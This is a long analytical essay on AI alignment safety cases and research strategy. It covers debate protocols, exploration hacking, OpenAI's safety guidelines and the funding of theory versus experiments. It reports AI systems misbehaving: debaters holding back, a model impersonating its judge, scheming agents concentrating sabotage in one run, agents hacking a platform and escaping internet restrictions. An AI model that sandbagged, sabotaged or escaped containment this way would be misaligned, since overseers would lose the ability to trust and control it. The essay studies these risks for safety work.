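| 1 | Training has stopped improving the debaters | Experiment | The developers can train for longer |
| 1 | The debaters are playing about as well as they can | Missing | The theorems don't describe this agent |
| 2 | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every argument in full | Theorem, under assumptions | False arguments can win |
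| 2 | Small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion | Assumption, with a blank evidence box | The agent gives no answer |
| 2 | The judges rarely make systematic mistakes | Experiments, mostly still to do | Training rewards wrong answers |
| 3 | Retraining keeps up with new kinds of work | Argument, plus checks on how the developers set it up | The error rate from training no longer applies |
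| 4 | Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Expert judgement | A few errors may be enough |
| 4 | The agent can't take Z bad actions in one run | Calculation from ε | Sabotage becomes possible |

### Exploration guarantees

Reinforcement learning strengthens only the behaviour a model tries. A debater may be able to make a strong counterargument but avoid it, so training never reinforces the argument and people never learn of it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking.

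For example, suppose a debater's usual arguments earn 0.5 points on average, and one that it avoids would earn 0.9. If it uses that argument once in 10 million debates and training lasts for a million, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that the argument comes up. The debater's score levels off at 0.5. The developers would see the same flat curve if 0.5 were the best possible score, so they can't tell from the curve whether the debater is playing well or holding back.

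An exploration guarantee is evidence that the model is not giving up much reward in this way. If R(m) is the average reward that model m earns and R* is the most it could earn with any strategy within its abilities, the developers need evidence that

R* − R(m) ≤ δ

for some small δ. The case needs this because the debate theorems are about debaters who play nearly as well as they can. Without the guarantee, the limit on errors in the second claim may be correct and still say nothing about the agent in the data centre.

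Buhl and colleagues prefer this problem to detecting scheming, which is hard to define. A debater that holds back loses reward whatever its motive, and developers can measure reward. But exploration helps only if the reward is right. Kenton and colleagues' model explored successfully and discovered that it could gain reward by impersonating its judge.

Nobody yet knows how to get a reliable exploration guarantee, which Buhl and colleagues call "a major gap" in their argument. They suggest having a trusted model write many arguments and comparing the best one's score with the more capable debater's. If the best of 100 earned 0.8 points and the debater earned 0.5, the debater would probably be holding back. If both earned 0.5, the developers would learn much less, because the debater may be able to make arguments that the weaker model would never produce. Buhl and colleagues also suggest freezing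 Alice and continuing to train Bob to beat her. If her score hardly fell, they would count that as evidence that she was playing her best. But Bob may be holding back too, particularly if he is a copy of the same model.

The other ideas include using the Alignment Research Center's heuristic explanations to judge why training levelled off, and practising on models that researchers have trained to underperform. In a forum version of the sketch, UK AISI strongly expects that a solution will require new techniques for examining a network's internals.

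Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main obstacle, but they say this is mostly a hunch. Training might also get stuck at mediocre play without the model intending it, and they have no good evidence against this. They assume that the model can't use knowledge of how its training works to manipulate that training, because they restrict the case to systems that aren't extremely superhuman.

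### What the theorem leaves to the judges

Nobody can check most of the agent's answers directly, so the second claim compares debate with an imaginary procedure, M, in which a simulated human judge rules on every branch of the argument. If each claim splits into ten smaller claims over six levels, M needs a million rulings, while a debate needs only one.

A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, but not that M's answers are true. A debater might use "safe" to mean "passed every test" in one subclaim and "unable to do harm" in another. Both subclaims could then be true and the conclusion false, and a judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice the change in meaning. Cross-examination can expose the change, but prover–estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

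The judges may also share a bias. Researchers can check for this by testing judges on mathematics, where the answers are known, but judges who do well there may do worse on questions about AI research. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the rate of systematic mistakes has to be. Most rulings would come from an AI that simulates human judges, and this AI might misrepresent them on purpose, perhaps to help the debaters. Buhl and colleagues hope to rule that out by testing whether the AI is capable of such deception.

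The two blank or half-filled boxes under this claim have different consequences for safety. If an argument isn't stable, the protocol returns no answer, which makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. The protocol still works as the theorem says if the judges are biased, but it trains the agent to repeat the judges' mistakes.

### From an error rate to a safe outcome

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues switch from an average-case standard to a worst-case one. The agent's error rate is an average, but they assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. They make this assumption because nobody can tell where the judges fail or what those failures would lead to.

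Suppose that one run consists of 2,000 actions and that sabotage requires ten bad ones. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the agent takes two bad actions per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 20,000. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the average rises to ten and the chance to 54 per cent. Underestimating ε by a factor of five, which could result from a failure in any of the first three claims, is therefore enough to invalidate the conclusion.

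A scheming agent also needn't spread its errors evenly. It could do nothing wrong in 99 runs and take 200 bad actions in the hundredth, while still averaging an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Retraining during the run would limit the damage only if the debates caught the first few bad actions. The developers reset the data centre so that runs can't coordinate, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might make matching choices without communicating. They also mention slow sabotage, in which each paper is slightly misleading but contains no false statement.

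All of this depends on the setting being low-stakes. If a single action could cause a catastrophe, the fourth claim would be false by definition, and retraining would come too late to support the third. Buhl and colleagues have some early ideas for high-stakes settings, such as generating many candidate actions and debating them before the agent takes any, but they are far from confident that these will work.

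### Why a better proof may not help much

Buhl and colleagues treat their claims as either true or false, but say that a real safety case should give probabilities. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests assigning a probability to each claim and combining the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk.

Suppose the developers give the first claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each of the others a 90 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance that the whole argument works is

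0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 36 per cent.

Making one of the last three claims certain would raise the overall figure from 36 to about 41 per cent. An exploration guarantee that brought the first claim to 90 per cent would raise it to 66 per cent. The argument needs every claim to hold, whether it is proved or measured, so more rigour on one claim can't make up for missing evidence on another. The 36 per cent is the chance that the argument holds, not the chance that the agent is safe, since an agent may be harmless even if the argument for its safety fails.

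Developers can add a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. For example, they could test whether the agent misbehaves when it has the opportunity and nobody seems to be watching. If this second argument had a 50 per cent chance of being sound, independently of the first, the chance that at least one was sound would be 68 per cent. Buhl and colleagues recommend combining arguments like this. The gain would shrink if both arguments relied on the same theory, as with Bowkis and colleagues' ten papers.

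They conclude that their argument is "not that strong with current techniques". So far, it has been useful mainly for identifying gaps, which became part of UK AISI's research agenda.

### What OpenAI requires

AI companies have to make decisions about models they already have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with a High level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model at the higher, Critical level, the same rule applies during development. OpenAI's leaders decide whether a model meets the standard, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee. The word "sufficiently" leaves them much more discretion than a numerical limit such as ε would.

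For most of 2026, OpenAI's evidence came from testing models and fixing the faults it found. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff tried a model built for long tasks and saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

OpenAI became stricter after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It also now expects staff to pause training work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to dismiss a risk, as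 Christiano does when he judges failure stories.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is the company's most explicit rule on evidence. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

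The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. These measures matter to OpenAI's argument because a model that is hiding something may still produce a good result. Exploration guarantees matter to debate for much the same reason. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

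Another member of staff has to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, as 卜淑情 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article in the Chinese financial press. The training team must respond, and then the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. The dissenter does the breaker's job, but against a company that wants to train its model. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* includes the worry that people assigned to argue for safety will reason towards the answer they want. A dissenting report is a sensible precaution against this, provided that the dissenter is free to reach unwelcome conclusions.

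OpenAI has acted on evidence of this kind. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its instructions than its predecessor in tests. After another model in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

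OpenAI applies the empirical-adequacy standard and borrows worst-case methods for parts of it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It therefore trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their containment. This tests the containment against capable opponents, but a failed attempt shows only that those models didn't find a way out, and they may not have tried their hardest. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether its protections together are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

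In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the September guidelines a great improvement, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that they rely on listing the risks. Buhl and colleagues' sketch has the same weakness, because its fourth claim depends on experts having thought of every important way the agent could do harm. Mowshowitz also wants an attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. He is surely right where the argument is about alignment, since a blocked attempt is evidence of misalignment as well as of working containment.

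On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported the newest proposal, which would extend the rule to other companies. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. At the first limit, developers would have to show how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI would define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without reaching the limit at which developers must provide evidence. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce it.

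Anthropic published safety case sketches in 2024, warning that they were neither a commitment nor a plan. The company thought that probably none of them would hold up in detail, and it hoped to have far more empirical evidence by the time it had to make a real case. The audit scores that Leike cites are evidence of this kind. They show that measured misbehaviour has fallen across successive Claude models, but they do not set an upper limit on how badly a model could behave.

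### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues take the strictest position in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers to have a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. For the agent in the data centre, the world model would have to include what staff do after reading a paper, and the specification would have to define sabotage. The developers could then ask for a proof that the chance of sabotage is below, say, one in a million. Under this approach, good behaviour in tests can't replace the proof, though the framework allows weaker and stronger versions of each part.

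The main objection is that nobody can verify the world model or the specification the way a computer can check each step of the proof. People have to compare the world model with observations, which may not include the rare situations that matter most. If the model leaves out the agent's ability to persuade its readers, the proof covers an agent that can't persuade anyone. Similarly, a specification that forbids only false statements would allow the slightly misleading papers that worry Buhl and colleagues. Koblitz and Menezes found similar omissions in the definitions behind security proofs, which concern much simpler systems. The approach looks more promising for a machine with a narrow job, whose surroundings engineers can fully describe, than for an AI that does research and affects the world mainly by changing what people believe.

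## How did theory-first and experiment-first research part, and what does each fund?

Several of the people who now disagree about the two standards used to be colleagues, and their disagreements predate the organisations they have since led or founded. Christiano, Irving and Amodei wrote the first paper on debate at OpenAI in 2018. By 2026, Christiano was running ARC, Irving had co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit, to work on theory, and Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic, whose alignment research is mostly experimental.

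### Christiano's two moves

Christiano worked on theory until 2016, then moved to more applied research. He says in the comments on *My research methodology* that he wanted to help get applied work going. That work started slowly. Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Christiano and a colleague, Alec Radford, tried to train a language model with human feedback that summer but couldn't get it to work.

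Christiano's theoretical views changed more slowly while he was doing applied work. By early 2018, he thought schemes like amplification needed fundamental extra ingredients, and he discussed this mostly with Irving. He recalls that Irving was never as worried. Christiano was looking at the worst case, while Irving wanted something "good enough to work in practice".

In 2021, Christiano left OpenAI, founded ARC and went back to theory. He denied that this was because he had decided the algorithms weren't ready. He also said he knew plenty of people who thought it was unreasonable both to leave theory in 2016 and to return to it. He expected applied work to eventually cost orders of magnitude more than theory, even if someone found a really good algorithm on paper. ARC also started a team that tested frontier models. The team later became a separate organisation, METR, led by Beth Barnes,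 who had run the human debates at OpenAI.

OpenAI made its largest commitment to the experimental route in 2023, when it promised Leike and Sutskever's Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team produced the weak-to-strong experiments, but OpenAI disbanded it within a year, after its two leaders left in May 2024. Leike continued the work at Anthropic.

### The laboratories' case for experiments

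Leike defends experiments by arguing that Anthropic can measure misbehaviour and has repeatedly reduced it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes a similar view of present systems. He wrote in *Import AI 461* that their surprising failures are "~fine" because the industry has learned to notice them and work on them. But he thinks developers need better techniques before AI systems build large parts of their successors, so he welcomed Resolution's launch.

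OpenAI has argued for dividing alignment research between frontier developers and independent teams. In February 2026, it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI set up. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large amounts of computing power. It also said it was essential to use iterative deployment, in which developers release systems in stages and learn from their use. But it wanted outsiders to do "research that would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". In Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, says that the hardest problems need independent teams to test different assumptions.

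Irving thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have roughly the same plan, which is to train a model to have a good character, use models to help supervise other models as they improve, and monitor the results closely. In his account, Anthropic mostly explains values in general terms and adds a few hard rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more emphasis on deferring to people. He thinks such a mixture of methods could work, but sees no strong argument that it will keep working.

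He also attributes the laboratories' preference for experiments to habit: their researchers have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments succeed, so they find it hard to work any other way. The companies might describe this differently, but that history is also a respectable argument for experiments, because a method with a long record of success deserves some trust until someone gives a reason to expect the record to end.

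### Irving's reason

Irving's reason is that AI may start to behave differently once it surpasses people. He and Amodei argued about this in 2018 or 2019. As Irving remembers it, Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving replied that none of the training data would come from the superhuman range, so nobody could know how the model would generalise.

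Irving's work at DeepMind on Sparrow, a model trained mainly to answer factual questions, added to his distrust. Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the researchers taught it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote horribly racist poems. Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better, but says people shouldn't rely on generalisation as much as they do. When he recently asked Anthropic's Claude Fable about his rental contract, it treated the question as a possible cyberattack.

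These anecdotes show that models can generalise badly, but not that they will do so when they surpass people. A stronger part of his argument concerns training at that point. A Go program trained for long enough against a weak opponent learns moves that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. Training on rewards from overseers who no longer understand the work would be like training against the weak opponent.

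Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, pointed out that this should make the AI less capable as well as less aligned. Irving answered that developers notice when a model is weak. During development, a version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, looked superhuman in games against itself but lost heavily to a human player, and the team fixed it. He imagined that tuning the oversight by trial and error would fail 20 per cent of the time for capabilities and as often for alignment. A capabilities failure wastes one generation of models, but an alignment failure lets a model take over. Over five generations, developers would expect to waste one, but would have only a 33 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover.

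Irving also rejects a more hopeful argument, which Reed attributed to Shah, that models trained only on tasks lasting a week or a month won't learn to try to take over the world, because they never have time to do so during training. Irving thinks this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A model that could do a week's work reliably might spend a week writing a plan that takes several years, then carry it out in week-long pieces.

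In 2022, Christiano was more optimistic than this about what experiments can reveal. In a discussion published by the AI safety company Conjecture, he said that most plausible approaches to alignment allow plenty of experimental feedback. If a method relies on understanding a model's internals, for example, researchers can test that understanding on a model that isn't yet dangerous. If deceptive alignment turns out to be a problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that people could study it in advance. But he also said that experiments could mislead, because a method that uses human ratings to reduce the risk of a takeover may work on models up to human level and fail only on more capable ones.

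### Confidence before training

Irving had wanted something good enough in practice, but he later co-founded an organisation that asks for more than tests. He was chief scientist at UK AISI and left because his family was moving back to the United States. In 2026, he and colleagues from AISI's alignment team joined with Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, to launch Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. Daniel Murfet, another founder, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work at Timaeus.

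In its launch statement, Resolution calls most work at AI companies "essentially reactive", because it produces methods that function but doesn't show when they will fail. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, the founders want reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will continue in situations people can't control. Some would come from a better scientific understanding of learning, and others from asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data.

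The founders don't expect to prove such theorems for neural networks. They plan to make assumptions about training, prove results under those assumptions, and use experiments to make real training match the assumptions as closely as possible. This is a weaker standard than Christiano's, as they hope only to increase confidence. They know of no single approach that is very likely to work, so they divide their effort among several, including scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory.

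The approach of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is closer to a worst-case standard. Its founders, who include cryptographers, argue that tests can find failures but "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent". They want to define safety properties in advance and design systems to have them.

Christiano also returned to theory in 2026, as executive director of ARC, which he had left in 2024 to lead AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He praises current work on how models generalise, on monitoring them and on detecting misalignment, but thinks many of these methods could fail together. For example, if very capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, no adjustment to the details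 of training would help. He regards ARC's mathematics as the most promising single backup plan.

He now thinks the large majority of alignment work should go toward scientific understanding, with a little effort on fundamentally new methods, so he isn't calling for most researchers to do what ARC does.

Much of the money for both approaches comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. It gave Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, and Resolution has no other funder so far. The money will pay for researchers and for AI models to assist them, but not for large training runs. Coefficient Giving also gave Redwood Research a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

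The table's staff figure for ARC is an estimate from *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of alignment research. Resolution's staff figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, and the Alignment Project's figures come from DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

| Programme | What it pays for | Resources |
|---|---|---|
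| ARC | Estimates of rare failures, meant to hold for every network | 1 to 10 full-time staff |
| Resolution | Theory, experiments based on it, and automation of both | $160 million, and nearly 30 staff within a few months |
| The Alignment Project | Independent research in fields from cryptography to cognitive science | £27 million for about 60 projects |
| Redwood Research | Experiments, and an investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face | A $36 million grant |

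OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic is another backer. Theorists may soon depend on these companies even more, since Resolution expects more donations after Anthropic goes public and from OpenAI's foundation. Resolution's founders stayed outside the labs partly because "we might need to yell" if they find that alignment is very hard, in which case they would be warning about companies whose success had helped fund them.

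### Where is extra effort worth most?

A funder has to decide how much each kind of work improves the chance of success. Suppose that alignment succeeds if research passes some unknown standard of quality. Extra work then matters most when the research is already close to that standard. A common way to represent this is the logistic curve,

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where P is the probability of success and x is the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). A small improvement in x raises P at the rate

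dP/dx = P(1 − P).

The chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when either outcome is 99 per cent likely. The same improvement is therefore worth about 25 times as much at even odds as at either extreme. *Success without dignity* uses this picture to encourage people, arguing that humanity isn't stuck at the bottom of the curve, so every improvement helps.

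How much a piece of research reduces the risk of an AI takeover depends on how high that risk already is. Christiano suggests that ARC's work over the next few years might cut it from 20 to 19.6 per cent. When the risk P is 20 per cent, P(1 − P) is 0.16, so the work lowers the log-odds of a takeover by about 0.004/0.16, or 0.025. Someone who put the risk at 99 per cent could agree that the work changes the log-odds by this amount, but would expect it to cut the risk by only 0.025 percentage points, one sixteenth as much.

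The formula can mislead when P is an average over different possibilities. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* compares two campaigns for a bill in a city council, each with an even chance of success. In one, the council members are undecided. In the other, the mayor has already decided and most members will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know which way. Campaigning is worth much more in the first case. Similarly, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 99 per cent chance of success, or hard, with a 1 per cent chance. The average is 50 per cent, but extra effort is worth 0.01, not the 0.25 that the formula gives for that average, because effort changes little in either case.

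This matters for the choice between theory and experiments because each may help in different circumstances. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that existing methods can work for superhuman AI, in which case success is 90 per cent likely and only experiments improve the odds. There is a 25 per cent chance that they can't, in which case success is 10 per cent likely and only theory helps. P(1 − P) is 0.09 in both cases, so the same improvement in the log-odds is worth

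- 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.0675 if it comes from experiments, and
- 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225 if it comes from theory.

Experiments are worth three times as much as theory, even though only theory helps in the worse case. But an extra researcher may achieve less in a crowded field. If each doubling of staff improves the log-odds by the same amount, an extra person among ten theorists achieves about ten times as much as an extra person among 100 experimenters. The extra theorist is then worth more than three times as much as the extra experimenter. The two would be equally valuable if there were three experimenters for every theorist.

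These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that a funder can pay for theory without accepting the worst-case standard. The funder only has to think that existing methods might fail and that few people are preparing for that. Irving uses a similar argument about crowding when he urges some safety researchers to leave the laboratories for governments or nonprofits. A researcher who does apply the worst-case standard would stop working on a method once there was a plausible way for it to fail, however well it performed.

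Money can correct an imbalance only so quickly. Resolution's founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may be competing with other new organisations for the same people. They also don't plan to train researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. A large grant to one theory group may therefore draw some theorists from other groups instead of increasing the total number.

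### What short timelines change

Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years but could take ten. Short timelines seem to favour experiments, because a theory that is ready too late is useless. Suppose superintelligence takes three years on average to arrive, with a constant chance of arriving at any moment. An experimental method that needs one year would then have a 72 per cent chance of being ready in time, compared with 19 per cent for a theory that needs five years.

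Irving replies that some of the theory might not take long, because few people have tried. He would like a mathematical model of an AI that relies on fast, unexplained heuristics, and thinks a good definition could lead to progress in six months or a year. He agrees that the outlook would be very poor if success required decades of deep mathematics.

Christiano argues for starting early because he doubts that people will have time to think later. If existing methods break down, he expects developers to have months or years to find new ones, but not decades. They would also be dealing with urgent threats, and AI's strategic and conceptual work might still be "slop" that only looks good in the short term. He also doubts that seeing the methods fail would provide much useful inspiration, because he thinks people can already see how they would fail.

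Christiano and Irving also disagree about how efficient the methods that come out of theory must be. Christiano rejects methods that cost far more than ordinary training, whereas Irving thinks the methods that work may be slower and more expensive. Irving would consider a method that was two to ten times slower if governments could arrange even a temporary pause. A pause would give researchers more time and let developers use methods that would be too slow or expensive in a race.

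### Can AI do the theory?

Resolution's plan depends on automation. If AI cut the time needed to develop the theory in the example from five years to one, the chance of having it ready before superintelligence arrived would rise from 19 to 72 per cent. But the same AI might also bring superintelligence closer. If the average time to its arrival fell from three years to 18 months, the chance of having the one-year theory ready would be 51 per cent.

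The founders give two signs that automation has become possible. Coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, so AI can run experiments, and frontier models have begun to contribute to mathematics. The founders mention the recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. They also argue that AI can go further in theory than in experiments because proofs are a better way to reject bad ideas, writing that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A computer can check a formal proof completely, so developers can reward an AI for finding one without trusting anyone's judgement.

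A valid proof may rest on assumptions that don't hold for real neural networks. Suppose an AI suggests 1,000 theorems, of which 900 are false, 90 are true but irrelevant to real networks, and ten are true and relevant. Checking the proofs would remove the 900 false theorems and leave 100, of which only one in ten is useful. An experiment that keeps the ten useful theorems but rejects nine tenths of the others would leave 109, of which again about one in ten is useful. Using both would leave 19 theorems, ten of them useful.

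This supports a more modest claim that the founders also make, that theory and experiments together filter out more errors than either does alone. They accept that their proofs will concern simplified models, so even a formally proved result could be tested further. The benefit also depends on the two checks failing in different ways. If the AI designs an experiment around the same wrong assumption as its theorem, the theorem may pass both checks.

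Another objection is that proving theorems may be the easy part. Resolution's founders say that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that current models lack the best human researchers' sense of which theorems are worth proving. An AI rewarded for proofs could choose a definition of "safe" that made its theorem easy to prove. Irving's answer is that people should choose the definitions, at least at first, while AI looks for proofs and counterexamples. This is reasonable, but the speed of the research still depends on a few people.

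Informal proofs are a weaker filter than formal ones, as the error in the first prover–estimator theorem shows. Automated alignment research has also produced more through experiments than through theory so far, including the training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found. Resolution's founders aren't confident that automating theory will work in time, partly for the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give.

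### How each side has changed the other's work

Theorists have often taken their problems from experiments. For example, the human debates at OpenAI exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, and Irving has spent much of his later work on debate trying to deal with it.

More recently, Owain Evans and others trained a model to write code with security flaws and found that it also began to praise dictators. Irving thinks this happens because a model learns from human writing which traits tend to go together, so that changing one changes others. OpenAI has found that the effects of training on good behaviour can spread in a similar way. Resolution now plans to develop a mathematical theory of these groups of traits, or "personas", hoping to learn which kinds of training would preserve good traits as a model becomes superhuman.

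Experimenters have in turn drawn on theory to decide what to test, as Mallen and colleagues did with the ELK report. Irving points out that current models become less accurate after a few turns of debate. Theorists can already study longer debates on paper, so he hopes they will identify problems that today's experiments can't reveal. Resolution would then show the laboratories that one algorithm fails in a simplified setting and another succeeds, and ask them to try the second at full scale.

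Resolution's founders say that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train frontier models. RLHF did, and Christiano and Irving both helped develop it, but they did so by running experiments at OpenAI.
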